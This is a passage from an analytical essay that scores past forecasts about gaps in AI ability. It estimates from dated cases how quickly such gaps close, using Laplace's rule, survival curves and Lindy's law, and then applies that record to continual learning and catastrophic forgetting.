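| Software tasks with good tests | The tests, or a reviewer | Success more often than *r*/*T* | Met on METR's tasks of several hours |
| Specialist facts used unchecked | Usually nothing | About 1 error in 200, or fewer | Not met from memory, where the most accurate model gets about 24% wrong |
| Office work handed over whole | A colleague, often late | No more errors than a competent employee makes | Not met in Epoch AI's test |
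| Driving | Nothing in time | Fewer injuries and deaths per mile than human drivers | Met for injuries where Waymo operates, unproven for deaths |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the recent Epoch AI test in the third row, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The reliability gap therefore counts as partly closed. Bender's claim that unreliability can't be fixed looks wrong for guessing, which developers have cut sharply when they tried, but Altman's estimate of two years was too short.

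## Comparing forecasts and bets with what happened

Dated forecasts are a useful check on hindsight because people made them before anyone knew the outcome. Without them, it is easy to think the closures were obvious all along.

### Mathematics came sooner than forecasters expected

In August 2021, when the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. His research group had helped create MATH, and at least one person had told them the benchmark was pointless because the problems were too far beyond any model. Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and models reached about 68%.

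The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about adversarial robustness, a gap that is still open. They expected networks to classify 70.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, a level that the RobustBench record didn't pass until 2023. They had also expected slow progress on a gap that soon closed.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck, because Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict the score in 2026, four years later, and the group gave a score above 50.3% only about a 25% chance.

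Forecasts improved after this shock. Steinhardt published his own prediction for June 2023 and his reasons for it. The result was 69.6%, slightly below his middle estimate, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. The median date they predicted for it was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. The same forecasters expected machines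 to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, so general caution about technology can't explain the low AI forecasts.

### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about dozens of milestones, asking when each would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged that 10 had happened by February 2023. The surveyed researchers had expected about 9 by then.

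The forecasts look more accurate overall than they were individually, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Progress was faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times nearer or further away, so they had no obvious overall bias toward early or late dates.

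The biggest errors came later, in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The table compares the two surveys' forecasts for some milestones with what happened. The first three outcomes are Levermore's judgements.

| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Not by February 2023 |
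| Fold laundry as well as people | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2016 | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Win the Putnam, a university maths contest | 2016 | 2051 | November 2025, on a past paper |
| Prove theorems fit for a top maths journal | 2023 | 2045 | May 2026 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |

The Putnam result is from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90. The last two outcomes are OpenAI's solutions to the unit distance and Navier-Stokes problems. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought the last milestone would take 27 years, and it took three. They could already try ChatGPT and GPT-4, so ignorance of language models doesn't explain their error, but they answered a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning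 model.

The surveys are less informative about human-level AI in general, because the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The form of the question mattered too. Researchers who named the year when they would give the milestone a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Forecasts that vary this much with the wording are little help in predicting whether a particular gap will close in five years or ten.

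### Forecasts that came too early

Many early AI forecasts were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. They had programs that could prove simple theorems and play draughts, and they assumed that the rest of intelligence would be no harder.

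Professional futurists haven't done much better. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by futurists including Ray Kurzweil. He recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised that people stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and used AI to help them. Hinton then told the *New York Times* that he had meant only reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so even a program that read every scan perfectly would leave much of the job undone.

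Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions every year and scores the old ones. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had also overestimated progress. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Taylor notes that the sample is skewed because people who make bold public forecasts about the next year or two tend to expect dramatic progress. Taylor's own 2023 forecast underestimated progress by doubting that models would be able to handle simple puzzles about repeating words by 2025. Taylor blamed the miss mainly on not foreseeing reasoning models.

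Scoring predictions as true or false also hides how far off they were. In 2024 Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marks the prediction false, but OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes solution about nine months after the deadline. The surveyed researchers' date for the same milestone was off by 24 years.

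Some of the predictions Taylor collected for 2026 have since come due. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work on their own for full eight-hour days by the middle of the year. METR's figures for April support this if models only have to succeed half the time, but not if they have to succeed 80% of the time. The forecast didn't include a success rate, so it can be judged either right or wrong.

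### Forecasts one year ahead

People did much better when they predicted specific scores only a year ahead. A group of 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, made forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
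| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This group was unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. They also overestimated public concern about technology, perhaps because they were so concerned about it themselves.

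People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Among the Forecasting Research Institute's participants, short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to opinions about long-term risk. A good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore little reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI, but a better reason to trust their forecast for a gap that already has a good test and a few years of scores.

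### Scoring 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus

In March 2026 the programmer davegoldblatt tried to score Marcus's whole record as a critic since the start of his newsletter in May 2022. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* describes using language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts and compare them with the evidence as of 2 March. Claude recorded each claim's date, type and target, along with a verdict such as "supported". ChatGPT separately sorted claims into 164 themes and checked them against AI companies' own documents, and a final step reconciled the two sets of results.

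Marcus was judged right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. His best claims were specific and technical, such as warnings about security holes. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, davegoldblatt added that the evidence was strongest against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made more often even as more evidence contradicted them. His predictions of a financial crash had not come true either, though many had no deadline.

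The dataset is a weak basis for any exact figure. No person checked the verdicts, and Claude gave no sources for them. When a reader asked why Claude had marked a claim about Tesla's marketing as supported, davegoldblatt conceded that the only answer was "Claude said so". He also agreed that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict. Checking a critic's claims against documents from the companies he criticises also introduces bias.

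Another reader found that many of the supported claims were opinions or things nobody disputes, such as that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Claims like these raise the share that Marcus got right without making him a better forecaster. The general pattern is more believable than the totals because it agrees with the record on individual gaps. Marcus was right that models invent facts and are easy to attack, but his essay saying that deep learning was hitting a wall appeared in March 2022, less than four months before the best score on the MATH benchmark passed 50%.

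### Being right about the next system

A critic can describe current AI systems accurately and still forecast later ones poorly, so descriptions and forecasts need separate scores. If GPT-3 fails at a task, that remains true whatever GPT-4 does. Suppose a critic publishes ten real failures of the newest model every year, and developers fix nine of them within two years. As a description of that model, each list is right ten times out of ten. As a forecast that the failures would last two years, it is right once.

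Marcus has also made some accurate forecasts. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following March, would still invent facts and make foolish mistakes, and it did. Early in 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of ten agreed tasks by the end of the year, and Taylor judged him correct. Both were near-term forecasts about reliability or broad competence, where progress has been slower than on benchmarks.

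The ten tasks come from a bet Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are much harder to judge, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or an Oscar-worthy screenplay, or making a Nobel-worthy discovery.

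If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should have accepted only if he was at least about 91% confident. He loses if AI fails at just the book, the screenplay and the discovery, even if it does the other seven. The outcome may therefore depend more on the judges' taste than on the technical weaknesses Marcus usually writes about.

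The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a longer record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he has promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many give a date with the label "no earlier than". For example, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such forecasts can fail only if the event happens before the given date, so they suit a sceptic and take decades to test fully. But they were useful in 2018, when car companies were promising driverless fleets within a few years. Brooks correctly expected a much slower rollout.

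Brooks also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on the next big thing after deep learning. He later counted this as correct, naming large language models. A year earlier he had thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic rules, the approach that Marcus favours. Language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so he scored himself generously.

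## Calculating a base rate from the cases

To calculate a base rate from the seven verdicts, a forecaster has to decide what counts as closing a gap. Under a lenient rule, a gap closes when systems pass the best-known test of it. A strict rule also requires them to pass altered versions of the test and succeed in real use.

| Gap | Declared | Lenient test | Passed | Strict rule met | How it closed, so far as it did |
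|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | 2016 | New tasks taught in a prompt | 2023 | 2023 | Scaling |
| Common sense | 2018 | WinoGrande and HellaSwag | 2023 | Open | Scaling, then reasoning training |
| Multistep reasoning | 2021 | MATH | 2024 | 2026 | Reinforcement learning on written working |
| Long context | 2020 | One planted fact in a million tokens | 2024 | Open | Changes to attention, training on long texts |
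| Sight and language | 2022 | Alexander's five drawings | 2025 | Open | New ways of joining images to language models |
| Adversarial robustness | 2013 | CIFAR-10 under attack | Open | Open | None yet |
| Factual and task reliability | 2023 | Specialist facts from memory | Open | Open | Training models to guess less, only in part |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. For sight and language, the table uses the date of Vitor's comment to Scott Alexander, because Bender and Koller's 2020 argument covered only models trained on text. For common sense, it uses the date of Marcus's 2018 statement, but Lenat had started work on the problem in 1984, and Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* still reported in 2019 that "What's missing is common sense."

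### The share that closed

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a few cases. Suppose every declared gap has the same unknown chance of having closed by now, and that before looking at any cases we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *k* closures in *n* cases, the best estimate is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one closed and one open. The lenient rule gives five closures in seven cases, so the estimate is 6/9, or 67%. The strict rule gives two closures, so the estimate is 3/9, or 33%. The reliability gap has partly closed, and counting it as closed under the lenient rule would raise the lenient estimate to 7/9, or 78%.

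Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true base rate lies between 35% and 91% by the lenient rule, and between 9% and 65% by the strict one.

The rule can be badly wrong when no attempt has succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied it to the arrival of AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. Treating each year since 1956 as a failed attempt gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. A more plausible starting assumption lowered the estimate to 4%. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* doubted that it makes sense to talk about a clear-cut first attempt.

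Both problems are smaller here, because a declared gap is easier to identify than an attempt at human-level AI, and some of these gaps have closed. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, adds half a closed case and half an open one instead of a whole case of each. It gives 69% and 31%, hardly different from Laplace's figures.

### A survival curve with the open cases kept in

The share of gaps that closed doesn't measure how long they took to close. It also counts a gap that critics declared in 2023 the same as one they declared in 2013, though the older gap has had ten more years to close. Averaging only the closed cases would be worse, because it leaves out gaps that have stayed open longer. The five lenient closures took 4.4 years on average and none took more than seven, but the gap in adversarial robustness has already been open for thirteen.

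Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For gaps in AI it works as follows:

1. Measure each gap's age from the year critics declared it.
2. At every age when a gap closed, count the gaps still under observation just before, *n*, and the ones that closed, *d*.
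3. Multiply the share still open so far by 1 − *d*/*n*.
4. Include a censored case, meaning a gap that is still open today, up to its present age and then drop it.

Under the lenient rule, this gives the following curve.

| Age in years | Under observation | Closed at this age | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 36% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 18% |

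The reliability gap was still open when it left the calculation at three years, so only four gaps remain at age four. The share still open falls below half at five years, which is the median lifetime. Under the strict rule, 80% of gaps are still open after five years and 53% after seven. The share never falls below 53%, so the median can't be estimated from these data.

The curve is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 36% in the table runs from about 5% to 70%, and the table's last figure depends on a single gap, adversarial robustness. Changing the starting date for common sense to 2019 lowers the median to four years, while changing it to 1984 raises the median to seven.

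Clark and colleagues also warn that the method is valid only if dropping out of observation is unrelated to what happens next. Here, that means a recently declared gap must be as likely to close as an older gap was at the same age. That assumption fails if developers have already closed the easy gaps and critics are now naming harder ones.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied this method to conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that half of them last a little over a century. The results closely matched a constant rate of solution, so an old conjecture was about as likely to be solved in the coming year as a new one. Bergal cautions that people may mainly remember old conjectures that were solved, and that especially hard ones may be more famous.

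### Lindy's law

A forecaster who knows almost nothing about a gap except its age can use Lindy's law. Suppose the chance that a gap is still open at age *t* falls in proportion to 1/*t*. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Of the gaps that reach age *t*, the share still open *x* years later is then *t*/(*t* + *x*), so

chance of closing within *x* more years = 1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*).

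The chance reaches a quarter when *x* is a third of the gap's age, and a half when *x* equals its age.

Alexander used this rule in two essays in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to people who say AI progress must eventually flatten. Alexander agrees, but points out that this doesn't establish when, and that forecasters wrongly predicted for years that solar power growth was about to level off. He dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it is seven years old, and he reports the chance that it ends within two more years as 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

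Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* supposes that human-level AI requires another invention as important as the transformer. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so the post gives a 25% chance of such an invention within 9/3 = 3 years. For an invention as important as deep learning, which it dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within 16/3, or about five, years. It concludes that needing a new kind of system is a poor reason to expect a long wait.

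The estimated wait depends heavily on how big an invention is needed. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If another step of that size would be enough, Lindy's law gives a median wait of two more years, because the last one was two years ago. The intervals between his last five landmarks also shrank from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2, and Lindy's law doesn't account for this. He expects advances to come faster than the law predicts and treats its estimate as an upper bound.

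The law can support both optimists and sceptics. If it holds for both the trend and the gaps, AI will probably keep improving until about 2033, and the thirteen-year-old gap in adversarial robustness will probably stay open until about 2039.

### What the law assumes

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can arise even when nothing about the gap changes. Suppose a gap has a constant chance *k* of closing per year, and that *k* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum *K*. If we knew *k*, the chance that the gap was still open at age *t* would be e^(−*kt*). Averaging over all the possible values of *k* gives

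(1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*),

which gets close to 1/(*Kt*) as the gap ages, as Lindy's law requires. A long-lasting gap doesn't become harder to close. Its age is evidence that it was hard all along.

The derivation assumes that *k* could be arbitrarily close to zero. If we knew that a gap had at least a 10% chance of closing each year, the law would eventually stop applying. The derivation also assumes that conditions stay much the same, or at least change in a regular way.

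People who accept the law can reasonably disagree about its exponent, which changes the forecast. Alexander writes that a process lasts "on average" as long again, but with an exponent of 1 that is the median, and the average is infinite. The chance that a process that has lasted seven years ends within the next two is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. Ord points out that the average remaining life equals the age only if the exponent is 2, which raises the chance to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. In a version by the writer Nassim Taleb, a thing's health drifts up and down at random until it fails. That version has an exponent of 1/2 and gives 12%.

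With an exponent of 1, the law gives these estimates for the gaps that are open under the strict rule:

| Gap | Age in years | Closes within 2 years | Closes within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 3 | 40% | 63% |
| Sight and language | 4 | 33% | 56% |
| Long context | 6 | 25% | 45% |
| Common sense | 8 | 20% | 38% |
| Adversarial robustness | 13 | 13% | 28% |

The law predicts that the older a gap is, the longer it will last. This prediction depends only on the gap's age, not on anything learned about the problem. It may be right about adversarial robustness, where years of work have brought only slow gains, but it is less convincing for common sense, where models already match ordinary people on written questions and most of the remaining gap is physical.

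Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticizes using such a rule when more is known. The rule gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it leaves out what we know about human lifespans. For gaps in AI, the equivalent knowledge is recent progress on good tests. A forecaster who has seen benchmark scores climb from 20% to 80% in two years shouldn't rely on how long ago the gap was first pointed out.

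This objection holds even if the rule's estimates are right on average. Suppose someone uses the rule in the middle of each year of a six-year gap to estimate how much longer the gap will last. Their first estimate, half a year in, is another half a year, which is five years too short. Their last, half a year before the end, is another five and a half years, which is five years too long. Three of the six estimates are too short and three are too long. Ord shows that this balance holds whatever the true pattern of lifetimes is, so it is no evidence that any particular estimate is close.

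A sudden change in who is working on a problem can also make its age a poor guide to how soon it will be solved. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Under Lindy's law, the conjecture had about a 1.2% chance of being resolved within a year. One such surprise proves little, because the conjecture was one of hundreds of open problems linked to Erdős. If 300 of them were that old, the law would predict about four solutions a year. But the law doesn't account for changes in conditions such as the arrival of AI solvers.

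### Counting computation instead of years

Developers have used far more computation each year, so a gap had more opportunity to close in 2025 than in 2013. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel interviews Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI.

Besiroglu says there that training computation grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after the 2012 network that started the boom. Over that period, AI gained roughly one major ability every three years, or one per three orders of magnitude: complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning and code.

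Computation grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about thirteen years, or roughly 0.73 orders a year. At that rate, the lenient median gap lifetime of five years corresponds to about 3.7 orders. Besiroglu thought there might be only three or four orders left before data centres, power and chip factories took a sizeable share of world output. That would leave room for about one more typical gap lifetime at the old pace. If computation then grew half as fast, a gap that used to last five years would last ten.

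The choice of unit can change a forecast a lot. When Davidson counted attempts by growth in total researcher-years instead of calendar years, the 4% chance rose to 8%. Counting by growth in computation raised it to 15%. Those inputs were growing quickly, so many more attempts fitted into the same period.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) bases his estimate on computation. He takes the human brain as proof that good enough learning algorithms exist, and puts an upper limit of 10^45 operations on the search that evolution needed to find them. He then treats each power of ten between the computation used so far and that limit as equally likely to be the one in which such algorithms are found. A thousandfold increase from 10^30 operations by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 remaining powers, which gives a 20% chance of success. If that fails, the next thousandfold increase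 covers 3 of the remaining 12, or 25%. Because the search has an upper limit, each failure makes success in the next stretch more likely, which is the reverse of Lindy's law. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for doubts about the model, and the limit itself is very rough.

Research effort is growing too. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the worry that the next big invention will be harder to find than the last. He replies that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and that AI itself will add to the effort. One could similarly argue that more researchers and better algorithms will make up for slower growth in computation.

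Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain why the reply may fail. Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so slower growth in computation can also slow algorithmic progress. In their main model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of METR's time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, they moved the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033. Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend they used, so both dates are probably too late, but the proportional relationship between growth in computation and growth in time horizons doesn't depend on them.

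An extension of the model adds researchers:

growth of algorithms = (*λ*/*β*) × [(1 − *α*) × growth of computation for experiments + *α* × growth of research labour].

Here *α* is the weight of labour relative to computation, *λ* measures how much discovery speeds up with extra effort, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The reply works only if *α* is large enough and research labour keeps growing quickly.

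Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have had the same effect as multiplying computation by 3.5 each year, or about 0.54 orders of magnitude. Adding Besiroglu's 0.73 for the growth of computation itself gives a total of 1.27 a year. If the growth of computation halves but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the total falls to 0.91, or 71% of its former rate. A gap that would have taken five years to close then takes about seven, rather than the ten it would take if the total rate halved.

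AI assistance might close the rest of the difference. METR (2026) cites researchers who report that AI makes them two to four times as productive, but notes that the publishers of those reports urge great caution. A single fourfold gain would be a one-time boost, so growth would stay high only if gains continued. So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

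### How much the choice of cases matters

The shares of 67% and 33% also depend on which gaps are in the table and how one counts them. Here is what Laplace's rule gives after some plausible changes:

| Change | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% |
| Double the open cases, to allow for forgotten ones | 55% | 21% |
| Split few-shot learning into its five parts | 69% | 23% |
| Add three vague claims as open | 50% | 25% |
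| Allow for shared causes | 60% | 40% |

The second row assumes that people forget half of all open gaps. Learning from little data in total and housework by robots could both be among the missing cases. But the count can also miss closures, because an ability that nobody declared out of reach isn't counted when it arrives. For example, Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, and it doesn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

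Splitting a gap into parts changes the count without adding evidence. Four of the five parts of few-shot learning have closed under the lenient rule, but three of those closed only on benchmarks, so counting the parts separately raises the lenient share and lowers the strict one. The larger number of cases also makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

The choice of test matters more than either of these changes. Under an intermediate test, which requires success on new or altered questions but not in real use, three gaps count as closed: few-shot learning, common sense in text, and multistep reasoning. The estimate is then 4/9, or 44%. Marcus applied a much stricter standard in 2024, when he judged that scaling had solved none of the problems on his own list. Zero closures in seven cases would give 1/9, or 11%.

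The table omits vague claims because nobody can say when they have failed. Three examples are LeCun's claim that a system trained on language will never approximate human intelligence, Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, and Marcus's claim that systems without internal models would forever resemble GPT-2. Counting all three as open gives the row above, while counting them as closed would raise the lenient share to 75%. Omitting them is reasonable when forecasting a testable gap, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to untestable gaps.

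The last row adjusts for the most serious problem, that the cases aren't independent. Better transformers and the money spent on training them contributed to all five lenient closures. Statisticians can allow for this by replacing the number of cases, *n*, with an effective number, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between cases. If *r* is 0.5, a guess for illustration, seven cases carry as much information as 1.75 independent ones. Both estimates then move toward 50%, which is what Laplace's rule gives when there is no evidence.

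The dates in the table suggest that the correlation is high. Critics declared the five gaps over six years, from 2016 to 2022, but systems passed all five lenient tests between 2023 and 2025. If each gap had closed at its own pace, the closing dates should have been at least as spread out as the declarations. It seems more likely that one wave of better models passed the tests for recently declared and older gaps at about the same time, but left adversarial robustness open.

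## Applying the record to a gap open today: learning after deployment

*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) describes continual learning as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Every employee does this. An accountant who joins a firm learns within months which clients pay late and which forms need rechecking, without forgetting how to add. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so each new conversation starts from the same point unless someone supplies notes or files. Patel called this the fundamental problem in June 2025. By then, researchers had known for 36 years about one reason it is hard to fix.

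### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on sums that include a two. It learned these easily but lost the earlier ones almost at once, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

A unit with two weights can show why training on a new task makes a network worse at an old one. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose that in task A the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, and training sets both weights to 1. In task B the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3, and the unit now outputs 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both tasks right, but training on task B alone doesn't change the second weight.

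One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In this case it gives 3 and −1. But someone has to store the old data, which may be enormous or private, and keep paying for the compute to train on it.

Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for the old task. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to minimise

*L* + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²,

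where *L* is the loss on the new task, *w*ᵢ is a weight, *v*ᵢ is its value after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, with *L* = ½(*w*₁ − 3)² and the other constants equal to 1, the first weight stops at 2 and the second stays at 1. The unit then answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so it is wrong by one on both. The penalty treats each weight separately and misses the fact that lowering one could make up for raising the other. DeepMind's network learned several Atari games in sequence this way, but it didn't play them as well as separate networks did.

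Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image tasks, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few units that the network hardly uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. Sutton and Javed have an interest in this claim because they have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

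These methods already work in some factories. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones, and cost-related measures were over 40% lower than with the alternatives. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a commercial version for cameras that inspect products. But these models do one narrow job with one kind of data. *CLDyB* (Chen, 2025) also found that leading methods tend to do badly when a program searches for difficult task sequences to test them on, so some of their success depends on the order in which tasks arrive.

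### What would count as closing it

Patel illustrated his complaint with a saxophone teacher whose students each play once, get it wrong, and leave. After each attempt, the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never held a saxophone. However good the instructions get, nobody learns to play. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do in any white-collar work. His claim was therefore mainly about timing, though he also expected that bigger models alone would not be enough.

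| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Who and when | Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 |
| Claim | Language models don't get better at a job over months, as people do |
| Class of systems | Language models, with any notes they keep |
| Kind of claim | Not soon, and not by scaling alone |
| Result that would close the gap | With no change of model, an agent improves at varied office jobs about as much as a new employee and keeps its old skills |
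| Would not close it | A better score from a newer model, or learning that vanishes when a task ends |

The model must stay the same because developers now release new models every few months, and an agent may do better in June than in January only because it runs on a better one. Learning an unfamiliar game on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count as learning after deployment either, because the test doesn't measure whether any of the learning lasts beyond that game.

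Critics should also decide in advance whether an AI's notes count as learning, because if notes are enough, AI doesn't need a new design to learn on the job.

### Scores on tests of learning over time

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of tasks in which what an agent learns from earlier tasks can help with later ones. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database's organisation changes, making part of what the agent has learned false.

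A strong model could do well here without learning anything, so the researchers ran every system twice, once with its memory and once starting fresh on each problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

The best result was a gain of 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt. Software designed to manage memory did no better. With GPT-5.4, the plain history gave a gain of 20.1%, a retrieval system called Mem0 gave 20.2%, and a notepad gave 7.8%. The most expensive system gave 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the plain history. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. Some, including GPT-5.4 with its whole history, lost almost all their advantage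 whenever conditions changed and then built it up again, which looks like forgetting even though their weights never changed.

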